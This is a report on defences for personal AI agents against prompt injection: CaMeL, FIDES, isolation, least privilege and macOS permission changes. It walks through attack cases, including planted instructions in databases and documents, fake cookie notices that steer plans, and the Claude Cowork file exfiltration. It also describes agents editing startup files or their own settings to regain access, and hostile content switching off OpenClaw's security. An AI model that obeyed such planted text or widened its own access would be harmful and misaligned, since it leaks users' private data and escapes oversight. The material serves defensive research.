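| 1. Find the latest meeting notes | The notes | A file the team can edit | The team |
| 2. Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address | An address | The notes, through the quarantined model | The team |
| 3. Have the quarantined model extract the document's name | A name | The notes, through the quarantined model | The team |
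| 4. Fetch the document with that name | The document | Anna's cloud drive, plus the notes, which supplied the name | Anna and Bob |
| 5. Send the document to the address | None until the policy allows the call | | |

Suppose the policy for the fifth line allows an email if every recipient may already read its contents, and otherwise asks Anna. The outcome then depends on what the notes contain:

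- With honest notes, the address is Bob's, Bob is one of the document's readers, and the email goes out.
- If an attacker has changed the address, the new recipient isn't one of the readers, so the interpreter stops and asks Anna.
- If an attacker has changed the document's name to that of Anna's tax return, Anna is the only reader, so the interpreter stops again.
- If an attacker has added an instruction to forward Anna's mailbox, nothing happens, because no line of the program opens the mailbox.

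An attacker could still get the agent to send Bob the wrong file, as long as Bob is allowed to read that file too. The policy also interrupts legitimate requests, because people often send a document that the recipient doesn't have yet. If Anna had never shared this document with Bob, the interpreter would flag the request to send it.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models a CaMeL-style agent in a small formal language and proves that changes to data labelled untrusted cannot influence any value that tests as trusted. The proof takes the labels as given, so it doesn't protect the agent if someone has labelled a stranger's file as trusted.

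CaMeL could also reduce how much private text leaves the computer. Extracting an address is easier than planning a task, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's computer. The company that runs the privileged model would then receive the user's request but not the emails or files.

CaMeL checks each call against its policies only when the program reaches it, so an unsafe program may run most of its steps before the interpreter stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it starts. In one of their examples, a program reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in the messages, and sends a message to that address. Under a rule that recipients must come from a trusted source, the check would reject this program before it ran, and the privileged model could then try to write a better one. The check treats loops cautiously,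 so it may also reject some safe programs.

### How CaMeL performs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent passes work to specialised agents, such as one for email and one for the calendar. Each agent ran CaMeL separately and without policies, so the results measure only the benefit of writing the plan before reading the data. Each rate covers 949 attacked cases.

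| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

CaMeL helped the older models most. GPT-5.5 had nothing to gain in this test because no attacks succeeded against it even without CaMeL. However, the test didn't include attackers who adapt, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's result as general robustness. Anthropic's coding test showed how much a stronger attacker can raise a low success rate. The main reason to want a design like CaMeL, even for a model that scores well, is that an attacker can't use better wording to get past a model that never reads the text.

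*The Framing Gap* (2026) tested attacks that reframed a request to leak a secret. They succeeded 32.5% of the time against SecAlign, which trains a model on both good and bad answers. None succeeded against an agent that split planning from reading as CaMeL does, although that agent lacked CaMeL's full interpreter.

All the attacks that still worked in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test exploited the handover between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent kept the database text away from its own privileged model, but put the summary into the message it wrote to the notification agent. The notification agent treated that message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that also emailed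 the data to an outside address.

The researchers fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and having the interpreter keep anything derived from a tool's output out of the instruction channel. No attack succeeded after this change. They also prove, under mild assumptions, that separately protected agents always have this weakness if any of their tools returns untrusted data. A personal agent that hands jobs to helper agents would therefore need the same fix.

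On 112 professional tasks with no attacks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. The separate data channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. The agents did worse partly because the privileged model has to write code for results it hasn't seen. To help it, the researchers had to add a description of what every tool returns. They expect the loss to shrink as models improve, and their results broadly support this. Ilia Shumailov worked on both CaMeL and the test, so the test isn't fully independent.

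### FIDES and information-flow control

Information-flow control, which Lahjouji and Colaco favoured in their survey as a defence against accidental leaks, is an older method from computer security. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to prompt injection in FIDES, a Microsoft research system.

FIDES labels each piece of data for trust and for secrecy. If the agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, the labels combine as follows:

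- *z* is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are trusted.
- readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

For example, if Anna, Bob and Carla may read one file, and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both.

Code then checks two policies. An action with consequences, such as a payment, may run only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it. A message may go out only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. The second policy doesn't stop an injection from triggering a message, but it limits who can receive the data.

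CaMeL fixes the plan before the agent reads anything, while FIDES plans one step at a time. FIDES hides untrusted results in variables, as Willison proposed, but its planning model can read a variable's contents when necessary. After that, the model's context counts as untrusted, and the policies block most consequential actions.

A task can avoid this if the planning model needs only a small piece of information. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting it finds to the calendar. A quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. A policy can let the planning model continue after seeing that answer, because one bit is too little to contain an instruction. The quarantined model then extracts the date and the guests into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar. A hostile email could add a false meeting, but it couldn't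 get the agent to send anyone a bank statement.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. These are the shares of user tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with labels and policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
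| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed about 52% of tasks, compared with 82% for the ordinary agent with no policies, when results are weighted by the number of tasks in each environment. Hiding data in variables recovered some of the usefulness lost to the policies, but far from all of it. FIDES did better with a better model, completing 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

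The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent and none against FIDES with policies. AgentDojo's own checks recorded three successes against FIDES, which the researchers discounted after inspecting them. The policies allowed some actions that an attacker might want, such as sending a Slack message that contained no link and revealed nothing secret, so the count of zero means that no attack broke the policies. The researchers had also labelled as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack uses, and the owner of a real laptop has no list of the fields an attacker will use.

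Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, reply that such comparisons exaggerate the drawbacks of labelling. The comparisons give the labelled agent no human help and let every action of the ordinary agent go through, whereas real products often ask the user first. An agent with labels has to ask only about actions that the policies can't clear. On AgentDojo, even basic labelling reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. An agent that took the policies into account when planning needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES.

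That agent can also ask the user to vouch for a whole email. If a user's husband emails ten errands, one approval can replace ten. But if the email contains a hostile eleventh item, perhaps in text the user can't see, the user has vouched for that too. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals when there were no attacks and assumed that the user would say yes.

### Six patterns and what each gives up

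Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six simpler or more general patterns that developers can use instead of building a full system like CaMeL or FIDES. Each pattern restricts an agent in a different way.

| Pattern | How it works | What the owner gives up | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Anything the developer didn't put on the list | Nothing, if it is in a tool's results |
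| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Changing the plan after reading something | Change the details of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't divide into separate documents | Get its own document misclassified |
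| Dual LLM | Willison's privileged and quarantined models | Plans that depend on the full text | Change what is in a variable |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Steps that nobody could foresee | Change a value in the program, unless a policy catches it |
| Context minimisation | The program removes the user's words from the context once they have served their purpose | Answers that depend on the exact wording of the request | Act through the data that remains |

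In one of the paper's case studies, a user asks an assistant to find all the tax-related PDFs and move them to a folder called Taxes, which is close to what people want from an agent on a personal computer. If the assistant can use any command, a hostile file could get it to do almost anything. Even if the assistant commits to a plan with only a "find" command and a "move" command, an injection could use those two commands to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

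The map-reduce pattern does better. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it concerns tax, and ordinary code moves the files marked yes. At worst, a hostile file ends up in the wrong folder. Checking each file separately sacrifices little, because whether a file concerns tax can usually be decided without reading the others.

Email is harder to protect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that a mail assistant's sequence of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote, so a fixed plan would make the assistant only slightly less useful. But suppose the user asks for a reply to a stranger that uses information from the user's recent emails. The quarantined model has to read the stranger's message and the private emails together. An injection in the message could get the model to hide private data in the reply using characters that don't appear on the screen, and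 the reply goes to the stranger, as the user intended.

### Tasks nobody can plan in advance

Some tasks require an agent to read something and follow the instructions in it. These tasks are the hardest for any defence that prevents data from influencing the agent's plan, and Wang and colleagues found that most benchmarks leave them out.

*Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a plan can fail. A user asks an agent to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended by email. A CaMeL-style program would search for an email from Bob about Airbnb, extract the listing and the dates, and book. If Bob put the details in a linked document, the program can't open it, because it has no step for doing so. If a stranger named Bob has also emailed about Airbnb, the program may book his listing instead. Nobody tested the program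 for these cases, because the model wrote it in seconds for a single use.

They propose replacing such improvised programs with workflows from a shared store open to everyone. A team of AI agents, with human experts where needed, would design, attack and test a workflow for each common kind of task. For the Airbnb request, the mail program might recognise a recommendation from a trusted booking site and show a "book this" button beside it. The user would click the button on the right email, so the agent would not have to search an inbox containing strangers' messages. An injection that fooled the model that recognises recommendations would result in a misplaced button.

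This is a sensible design for bookings, but Geambasu and colleagues have published no experiments, and it works only if people's requests are similar enough to reuse workflows. If the store has no match, the user has to wait for a new workflow, accept a refusal or let the agent improvise after all. Geambasu and colleagues also expect attackers to try to plant workflows with hidden back doors in the store, and ClawHub's malicious skills show how quickly criminals can find a popular registry.

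Agents that work through the screen are even harder to plan for, because they normally look at the screen before every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents by having the privileged model write branches in advance for pop-ups, failed clicks and other likely events. The plans averaged 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls in AgentDojo.

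They report that this design kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, but that figure counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 109 of the test's tasks without the defence. With it, 62 of those tasks were completed, but only 31 on the first attempt. On a real computer, a failed attempt might already have sent emails or deleted files.

CaMeL used 1.88 times as much text as the undefended agent. An adapted version of FIDES used 29.6 times as much, because it sent the whole history to the planning model at every step.

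### False data and wrong policies

A fixed plan stops an attacker from adding actions, but the attacker may be able to choose among the actions already in it. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Their agent's plans routinely included a step to find and dismiss cookie notices, since so many websites have them. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The quarantined model identified it as real, and the agent, still following its plan, clicked it and went to the attacker's site.

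Checking the quarantined model's answers against the page's source or against a second model's view of the screen did not reliably stop the attack. Policies are also less useful for agents that click on a screen, because code can check the recipient in a call to send an email but can't tell from a click's position what the click will do.

Text-based agents have a similar problem with the false data that Choi and colleagues injected. CaMeL's labels can help if they separate an email's real sender from the words in its body, but they can't show whether those words are true.

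Data can also leak through an agent's choices. FIDES controls direct copying, but Costa and colleagues note that someone who sees which tools the agent calls may still learn a little. If an agent visits a clinic's website only when an email mentions an illness, anyone who sees the visit can infer that an email mentioned one. Blocking every such leak would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something private.

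Someone also has to write the policies. A company can employ a person to decide who may receive which documents, but Anna would have to decide this herself for her clients, her choir and her children's school. If her policies are too strict, the agent will ask questions until she stops reading them, and policies that are too loose will let it leak her tax return. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden and says that prompt injection is not fully solved. Willison calls CaMeL the first mitigation he has seen that claims strong guarantees, but the idea of ordinary users thinking about security policies makes him "deeply nervous". He hopes for well-chosen defaults and a clear interface.

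Google and Microsoft have released research code for CaMeL and FIDES, but little public evidence shows that either system runs in a consumer agent. Codex, for example, still puts tool results in the same context as the user's request. OpenAI's link check and Lockdown Mode also rely on fixed rules outside the model, but those rules restrict where data can go. The model that chooses the next action can still read text written by strangers.

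## What do sandboxes and separate machines protect?

An owner can also leave the model as it is and limit what the agent program can reach, which security engineers call isolation. Even if a stranger's email completely fools the model, the program can use only what is inside the boundary set for it. Isolation can protect the rest of the computer well, but it does little for an online account that the owner has signed the agent in to, because signing in gives the agent access to the account wherever it runs.

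### From a suggested folder to a rented computer

The weakest boundary is a request to the model to stay in a certain folder, because it is only text in the context and fails as soon as other text steers the model. In February, McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, found that OpenClaw's system prompt suggested that the model leave files outside the working folder alone unless the user explicitly asked for them, and that nothing else stopped the model from opening them. OpenClaw offered a sandbox, but until the owner turned it on, commands ran with full access to the system. The settings page could also mislead a careful owner, because a display fault showed the tool for fetching web pages as off when it was on.

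An operating-system sandbox limits what the agent's commands can access, without relying on the model. The agent program starts each command inside the sandbox, and macOS or Linux then blocks any access beyond the limits, including access by other programs that the command starts. The rest of the agent program may still run outside the sandbox with the owner's full permissions, and the sandboxed command may still be able to read much of the disk.

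A separate user account relies on the rules that already keep one person's files from another on a shared computer. If Anna, the translator, created an account for her agent, the agent couldn't open her private documents, her SSH keys or the browser profile where she is logged in to her bank. The two accounts would still share the operating system, the installed programs, the internet connection and any folder open to everyone. Unlike a good sandbox, an ordinary account doesn't limit where a program can send data.

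A program in a container sees only the files packaged inside it and any folders the owner adds. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces this limit. On Linux, the container shares that kernel with the rest of the computer, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape. Owners can also weaken a container by putting too much in it. Anthropic advises checking which folders the agent can change, which credentials it can reach inside the container, and where it can connect. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if Codex runs in a container without its own sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

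A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the software that simulates the machine enforces the boundary. Anthropic considers a dedicated virtual machine the strongest separation among the options it compares for Claude Code. The virtual machine still shares the physical computer, usually its internet connection, and any folders the owner connects. An owner who suspects an attack can delete the virtual machine and start again, which removes a malicious program but not a false note the agent saved in an online account.

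Running an agent on a spare computer physically separates it from the owner's main computer. The two machines may still share a home network, including any family storage drive on it, and any accounts the owner uses on both.

A cloud computer keeps the agent off the user's own machine, and the provider enforces the boundary. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex is a strict example. During setup, it can use the network to install the software a project needs, and it has access to any secrets the user has configured. The system removes those secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent is offline by default. This suits coding because the project can be loaded in advance, but an agent that handles mail needs a login and a connection the whole time.

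### Why file limits and network limits need each other

An attacker who wants Anna's SSH keys needs an agent that can read them and send them somewhere. File limits can block the first step, and network limits can block the second. Either would be enough if it were perfect, but every useful sandbox has gaps. The agent has to read its working folder to do its job, so file limits alone leave that folder exposed. A translator's folder may contain a client's unpublished contract. Most agents also have to connect to a few addresses, so with network limits alone, any file on the disk could still leave through those addresses.

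The two limits also protect each other. Anthropic warns that an agent with unrestricted file access can tamper with other parts of the system to regain network access. For example, it might change a file that runs automatically when the owner next opens a command line. That file would then run outside the sandbox, where the network limits don't apply. The agent could also edit its own settings to give itself more access next time. Similarly, MITRE found that hostile content could get OpenClaw to turn off its security features.

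Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from changing the program's own settings and the command line's startup files, even in folders where they can otherwise write. The user can't exempt one of these files without turning off file isolation entirely. Codex similarly makes its configuration folder inside the project read-only.

These limits don't keep text from the model's provider. Anthropic states that the user's prompts and the files Claude reads go to the company, or to another provider the user has chosen, with or without a sandbox.

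### What Codex and Claude Code allow by default

Codex turns its sandbox on automatically in its default permissions mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. When both are on, their defaults for commands look similar, but the sandboxes differ in what else they cover.

| Default | Codex on the user's computer | Claude Code with its sandbox on |
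|---|---|---|
| Where commands can write | The project folder and temporary folders | The project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added |
| What commands can read | Files generally, unless the user blocks some | Almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials |
| What commands can reach online | Nothing without approval | Nothing without approval |
| Built-in tools for reading and editing files | Inside the limits | Outside the limits, under separate permission rules |
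| Protection when run directly on Windows | Yes | No |

Both sets of defaults restrict writing much more than reading. This suits programmers, whose commands need to read tools and libraries all over the disk and who mostly fear damage to a project. It suits a family laptop less well, because the harm there comes from reading private files such as a medical letter. If Anna turned on Claude Code's sandbox and changed nothing else, its commands could still read her tax return, and only the network limit would stop them from sending it elsewhere.

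A user can make the sandbox stricter. Claude Code has one setting that blocks reading outside the working folders and another that hides particular credentials, but it has no built-in list of credentials to hide. Codex lets users make chosen files unreadable. It also recommends read-only mode for folders without version control, which programmers use to record and undo changes. Nearly every folder on most home computers lacks version control.

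Claude Code can also let a command use a credential without reading it. The command gets a placeholder, and a program outside the sandbox swaps in the real value when the command contacts an approved site. An attacker who controls the command can't steal the credential from it, but the command's requests still carry the user's authority, so the attacker may be able to misuse the account while the agent is running.

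By default, Claude Code can run some commands outside its sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a required Linux package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has set it to stop. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. In manual mode, it asks the user first unless the user has already written a rule allowing that command. The user can turn these retries off.

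Codex's web search is separate from the commands it runs. By default, it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, which reduces the chance of encountering hostile text that someone has just posted. OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI's policy allows network access to expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

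### The allowed address in Claude Cowork

A list of expected destinations also failed to protect files in Claude Cowork, which ran its commands in a virtual machine that blocked almost every address on the internet. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after Anthropic released the product in January 2026, showed that files could still be sent to one of the few open addresses, Anthropic's own.

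In PromptArmor's test, a user connected a folder of confidential property documents and asked Cowork to analyse them with the help of a document found online. Cowork followed instructions hidden in the online document and uploaded a loan estimate, which included financial figures and partial social security numbers, to the attacker's Anthropic account. It never asked the user for approval. This test used Claude Haiku, a small model. In a different test, an injection also got the stronger Opus 4.5 to send customer records out by the same route.

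Nothing escaped from the virtual machine into the rest of the computer, and the network filter allowed only the addresses on its list. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, explains that the list was meant to prevent this kind of theft. But the filter checked only which company would receive the data, not whose account there. Any service where strangers can open accounts has the same problem. Anthropic now warns Claude Code users that allowing a site as broad as GitHub can open a path for data to leave, and that its filter by default checks only the site's name and doesn't examine encrypted traffic.

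The case also shows a drawback of putting more of an agent inside the boundary. Anthropic offers a tool, still in preview, that runs all of Claude Code in a sandbox, so that its file tools and add-ons are under the same limits as its commands. Claude Code must contact its model, so the user has to allow the provider's address. A sandbox around only the commands can block their access to that address, because the part of the program that talks to the model runs outside it, but the file tools then run outside it too. Neither arrangement is clearly better for everyone. A filter that could distinguish the user's own account with the provider from a stranger's would make the wider sandbox much safer.

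Johann Rehberger had already reported the flaw in Claude's chat product, and PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged it without fixing it. Anthropic told Cowork's users that the product was a research preview with unique risks and advised them not to give it access to sensitive local files. PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was also encouraging people to use Cowork to organise their desktops, which is a fair objection because desktops often contain sensitive files. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine to restrict file access.

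### A spare computer with the real mail on it

The levels of isolation differ most in how well they protect the owner's disk. This table assumes that the agent has an internet connection and is signed in to its owner's real mail account.

| Isolation | Reading private files | Damaging the machine | Sending data out | Misusing the mail account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folder by convention | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection |
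| Sandbox around commands | Only for files the owner blocks | Good outside the writable folders | Good for commands, except through allowed sites | Little or none |
| Separate user account | Good for files closed to other accounts | Good for the owner's files and most of the system | None by itself | None |
| Container | Good, except for shared folders | Good, except for shared folders and kernel flaws | Only with a network filter | None |
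| Virtual machine | Very good, except for shared folders | Very good, except for shared folders | Only with a network filter | None |
| Spare computer | Very good, except for copied or synchronised files | The damage stays on the spare computer | Only with a network filter | None |
| Cloud computer | Very good, except for uploaded files | The damage stays on the provider's machine | Depends on the provider's filter | None |

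Suppose Anna buys a second-hand Mac for her agent and signs it in to her usual mail. The agent can no longer reach the photographs and tax returns stored only on her laptop. But when the hostile email from the earlier example arrives, the agent still sends her bank statement to the attacker, using the same tool calls as before and without access to the laptop's disk. A network filter wouldn't help much either, because it has to let the agent use the mail service, which will deliver a message to anyone.

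The mailbox can put other accounts at risk too, because many services send password-reset links by email. If Anna also signs the spare Mac in to her Apple account, iCloud may copy her photos, documents and saved passwords onto it. That would put much of the first computer's contents back within the agent's reach.

1Password, which makes a password manager, describes a customer who did this better. The customer was alarmed by how much OpenClaw could access on a main laptop, so they gave the agent its own Mac mini and separate email and 1Password accounts. An attacker who steers this agent can misuse only the agent's accounts and whatever people have shared with them. The separate accounts probably protect the customer more than the separate computer does. OpenAI also lists a separate identity among its safeguards for the persistent agents it runs internally, alongside the Codex sandbox and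 automatic review.

### What a dot keeps off the laptop

OpenAI's dots give their owner a cloud computer that needs no setup. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) calls this computer a protected workspace.

If a hostile web page gets a dot to run a malicious program, the program runs on the dot's cloud computer. It can't search the owner's diary, SSH keys or browser sessions, because those are on the owner's laptop. This is a large improvement over running an agent on an everyday computer with no sandbox, and it takes no technical skill.

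But the arrangement moves more data to the provider. When an agent on a laptop copies an invoice from a mailbox to a folder, the invoice may never reach the model's provider. If a dot does the same task, the invoice goes to a computer that OpenAI provides, even if the model never reads it. That computer also holds any other documents the dot downloads or creates and the login sessions in its browser. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* warns that agents in general will store people's data in the cloud, beyond their reach.

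Accounts connected to a dot are as exposed as they would be if it ran on a spare Mac. OpenAI warned users of its earlier cloud agent, ChatGPT agent, that signing it in to websites or enabling apps let it reach emails, files and account settings and act on them, for instance by sharing a file. OpenAI places other checks on what a dot may do with an account, but these are separate from the cloud computer. A user can also give a dot access to their own laptop. While that access lasts, the dot can reach the laptop's files, which removes the main security benefit of the separate computer.

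### What isolation costs

The only published measurement of a benefit concerns convenience. TrueFoundry, a company that markets security for Claude Code to businesses, reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal testing. Anthropic says Claude can run commands inside the sandbox without asking because the sandbox's limits contain them. OpenAI says Codex's sandbox reduces approval fatigue for the same reason. People may well read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them, so the change could improve security, but the 84% figure doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

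Many ordinary programming tools fail inside Claude Code's sandbox, according to Anthropic's troubleshooting advice. Docker, the most widely used container software, doesn't work there at all. Most database programs can't connect, even to a site the user has allowed, and on a Mac several tools for managing cloud services may fail their security checks. Anthropic gives no figure for how many tasks this prevents.

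When the sandbox stops a tool from working, users can let the tool run outside it, where it has their full access. These exceptions can allow more than they appear to. For example, if the user exempts a script stored in the project folder, Claude can rewrite the script and then run it outside the sandbox. If the user adds an exception each time something breaks, the sandbox may eventually cover only harmless commands.

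A more basic objection is that isolation removes the access that makes a personal agent useful. An agent in a virtual machine with no files or accounts is very safe, but it can't do any of the errands Anna wanted it for. Privacy International, which is critical of these products, agrees that they become more useful with more and better data, and expects this to tempt companies to loosen their controls.

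The objection is weaker for files, because few errands need the whole disk. Anna can connect one folder of scanned receipts to a virtual machine and let the agent sort them. She loses almost nothing by keeping everything else out of its reach, but she has to choose the folder herself and notice if somebody has saved a passport scan in it.

The objection is mostly right for mail. The agent found the receipt for the father's iPad only because it could search years of private email, and no sandbox can allow that search without the danger that comes with it. Anna could give the agent its own email address and forward the receipts it needs, but she would first have to find them herself, which is the task she wanted the agent to do.

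## What should an agent be allowed to do, and who approves it?

An agent that searches its owner's mail needs some access to that mail, but the owner can limit how much access it gets, how long the access lasts and which actions have to wait for approval. Security engineers start from least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task needs.

On a personal computer, the owner usually approves a permission once, for one errand, and it stays in place for every later errand. 1Password argues that this fails with agents because the agent, its tasks and the context all change, so the agent uses an old approval in ways nobody expected. 1Password sells an alternative, but it is right about the problem. If someone lets an agent read their mail to find one receipt, the agent can still read their mail when a hostile message arrives later.

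### Ways to give an agent less

An agent with read-only access to a mailbox can read messages but can't delete them or send new ones through that connection. It can still pass what it reads to another tool, so read-only access protects mail from damage much better than from theft.

Limiting the agent to one folder or one mail label helps protect against both prompt injection and exposure of private data. If the agent can open only messages labelled "Travel", it can't read a hostile email or a bank statement that lacks the label. Someone has to apply the label, though, and a mail rule that labels every message containing the word "hotel" would again let any stranger get an email to the agent.

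A short-lived token stops working after, say, an hour. A thief who finds it in a transcript a week later can't use it, but an attacker who steers the agent during that hour can.

An agent can also have accounts of its own. Alpert (2025) suggests that companies give agents their own credentials that don't carry all the permissions of the person who started the agent. A family could do something similar by sharing one calendar with the agent's email address instead of signing it in to a parent's account.

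How well a daily spending limit protects the owner depends on how quickly they notice misuse. If a card lets the agent spend *c* a day and the owner takes *d* days to notice, they can lose up to *cd*. With a limit of €50 a day, someone who checks their statement once a month could lose €1,500. A card number that works for only one payment prevents losses from adding up this way.

### Booking the trip Anna suggested

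Suppose Anna, the translator, emails her brother Tom about a weekend in Vienna, and Tom tells his own agent to "book the trip Anna suggested". An agent with Tom's full access could use his whole mailbox, his files, his everyday browser and his usual bank card. The errand needs much less:

| Step | Narrowest access that works | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Find the suggestion | Read messages from Anna's address in the past month | All other mail, and sending or deleting anything |
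| Check the dates | See when Tom is free | What he is doing at other times, and with whom |
| Compare trains and hotels | A browser with no logged-in accounts | Mail, files and saved addresses |
| Sign in to a travel site | One account, until the booking is finished | Every other account |
| Fill in the booking | Tom's name, phone number and email address | His passport number, unless the site requires it |
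| Pay | A card number that works once, today, for up to €400 | His bank account and usual card |
| Record the trip | Add one calendar entry | Existing entries |

The travel site emails the confirmation to Tom, so the agent doesn't need to send any mail. If Tom wants Anna to know, he can tell her himself or let the agent send one message to her address.

A stranger's email can't steer this agent because the agent never reads it, although an attacker who had got into Anna's account could still write to it. Hostile text in a hotel listing could also lead the agent to book a bad room or type something from Anna's message into a form. Tom could therefore lose €400 and have some family news leaked, but his tax return would not be exposed. Because the agent has a little private data, some untrusted content and a way to send data out, Tom would need to approve the booking under Meta's Rule of Two.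 The program could reduce the risk by closing the mailbox before it opens the browser and carrying over only the city and dates.

The plan fails if Anna made her suggestion in a chat message. The agent would find nothing in the mail and have to ask Tom for access to that conversation. This interruption is a minor annoyance, and it is far safer than giving the agent access to every conversation in advance.

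Few people would set up seven permissions for a weekend away, and many services don't offer such narrow limits. A mail service may let an agent read either the whole mailbox or nothing, with no way to restrict it to one sender's messages. Most households will therefore apply least privilege only if the agent's maker or the operating system makes a narrow permission as easy to give as a broad one.

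### What macOS 27.3 changes

On 2 October, Apple announced that it would require a more explicit action from users before an app gets Full Disk Access (Levytam, 2026, *Apple to Require More Explicit Action for Full Disk Access on Mac*). The permission exists so that backup programs can copy everything. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*, Apple said some developers were using it in ways that could expose files, mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding the risk. Apple added that more capable and autonomous agents would increase the danger, and that a communication app with this access can also compromise the privacy of the people its user writes to. The announcement came soon after the dispute over Muse and Jason Aten's messages.

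Apple gave the details on 16 November, with the second test version of macOS 27.3. According to *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026), when a user adds an app to the Full Disk Access list, the default button is now "Choose Folders", which gives the app access to only the protected folders or apps that the user selects. To give full access, the user has to click "Bypass System Protections" and then a separate red button for each type of data the app could reach. The button that turns on Full Disk Access becomes available only after these clicks, and the user then has to enter a password and confirm the change. Once access is on, the settings page permanently shows a red stop sign beside the app.

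This should mean that users no longer have to give an agent access to Messages just to let it search their mail. The choice is still fairly coarse, since it covers all of Mail rather than one label or sender.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, reports that Apple also split Device Control and Data Access, the permission that lets an app control the Mac, into two settings, "Accessibility" and "System & App Protection Override". Users can limit an app to the apps or folders it needs, and can make it ask each time it needs access. A menu bar indicator shows when one app controls another through the override. These limits matter because, in Reuters's tests, Muse could get the text of Signal messages on a Mac through accessibility and screenshot tools.

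Early testers complained that they couldn't dismiss the indicator, even for window-management apps they had already approved. If a harmless utility keeps the indicator on all day, the user will probably have stopped noticing it by the time an agent triggers it.

The new screens appear only for new requests, and earlier permissions stay in force. An agent that was given Full Disk Access in September will keep it until the user removes it in the settings. Developers of backup and assistive software can also apply to Apple for an entitlement, an authorisation that keeps the earlier, simpler process for new installations.

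macOS 27.3 had not reached the public by 7 December. MacRumors' *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026) reported another test version on 1 December, and Levytam (2026), in *Apple Releases macOS 27.3 Golden Gate Release Candidate [Download]*, reported the release candidate six days later. A release candidate is normally the last test version, so the public release is probably close, but most Mac owners don't yet have these controls.

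### Objections to Apple's design

The changes reassured some people who had feared worse. Tsai quotes John Gruber's view that they give users more control over their Macs, and Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, also came to view them more favorably.

Tsai mainly objects that apps have no programming interface for any of this. An app can't tell the system which folders it needs or find out which ones the user has let it access. Its developer has to write instructions telling the user to select the right folders by hand on the settings page. In *Detecting Full Disk Access on macOS 27*, a developer reports that even an old workaround for checking whether the app had full access no longer works. If users don't know which folders to choose, Apple advises them to contact the developer.

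This is a serious weakness for agents because the access they need changes with each task, unlike that of a backup program, which needs the same access every day. With a proper interface, Tom's agent could request one folder for one task, and macOS could show him the request in its own wording. Without one, the agent has to explain what to click, and a badly designed agent may tell him to give it access to everything. Kevin Grant, a developer whom Tsai quotes, doubts that apps will handle every combination of permissions or that users will understand what each one implies.

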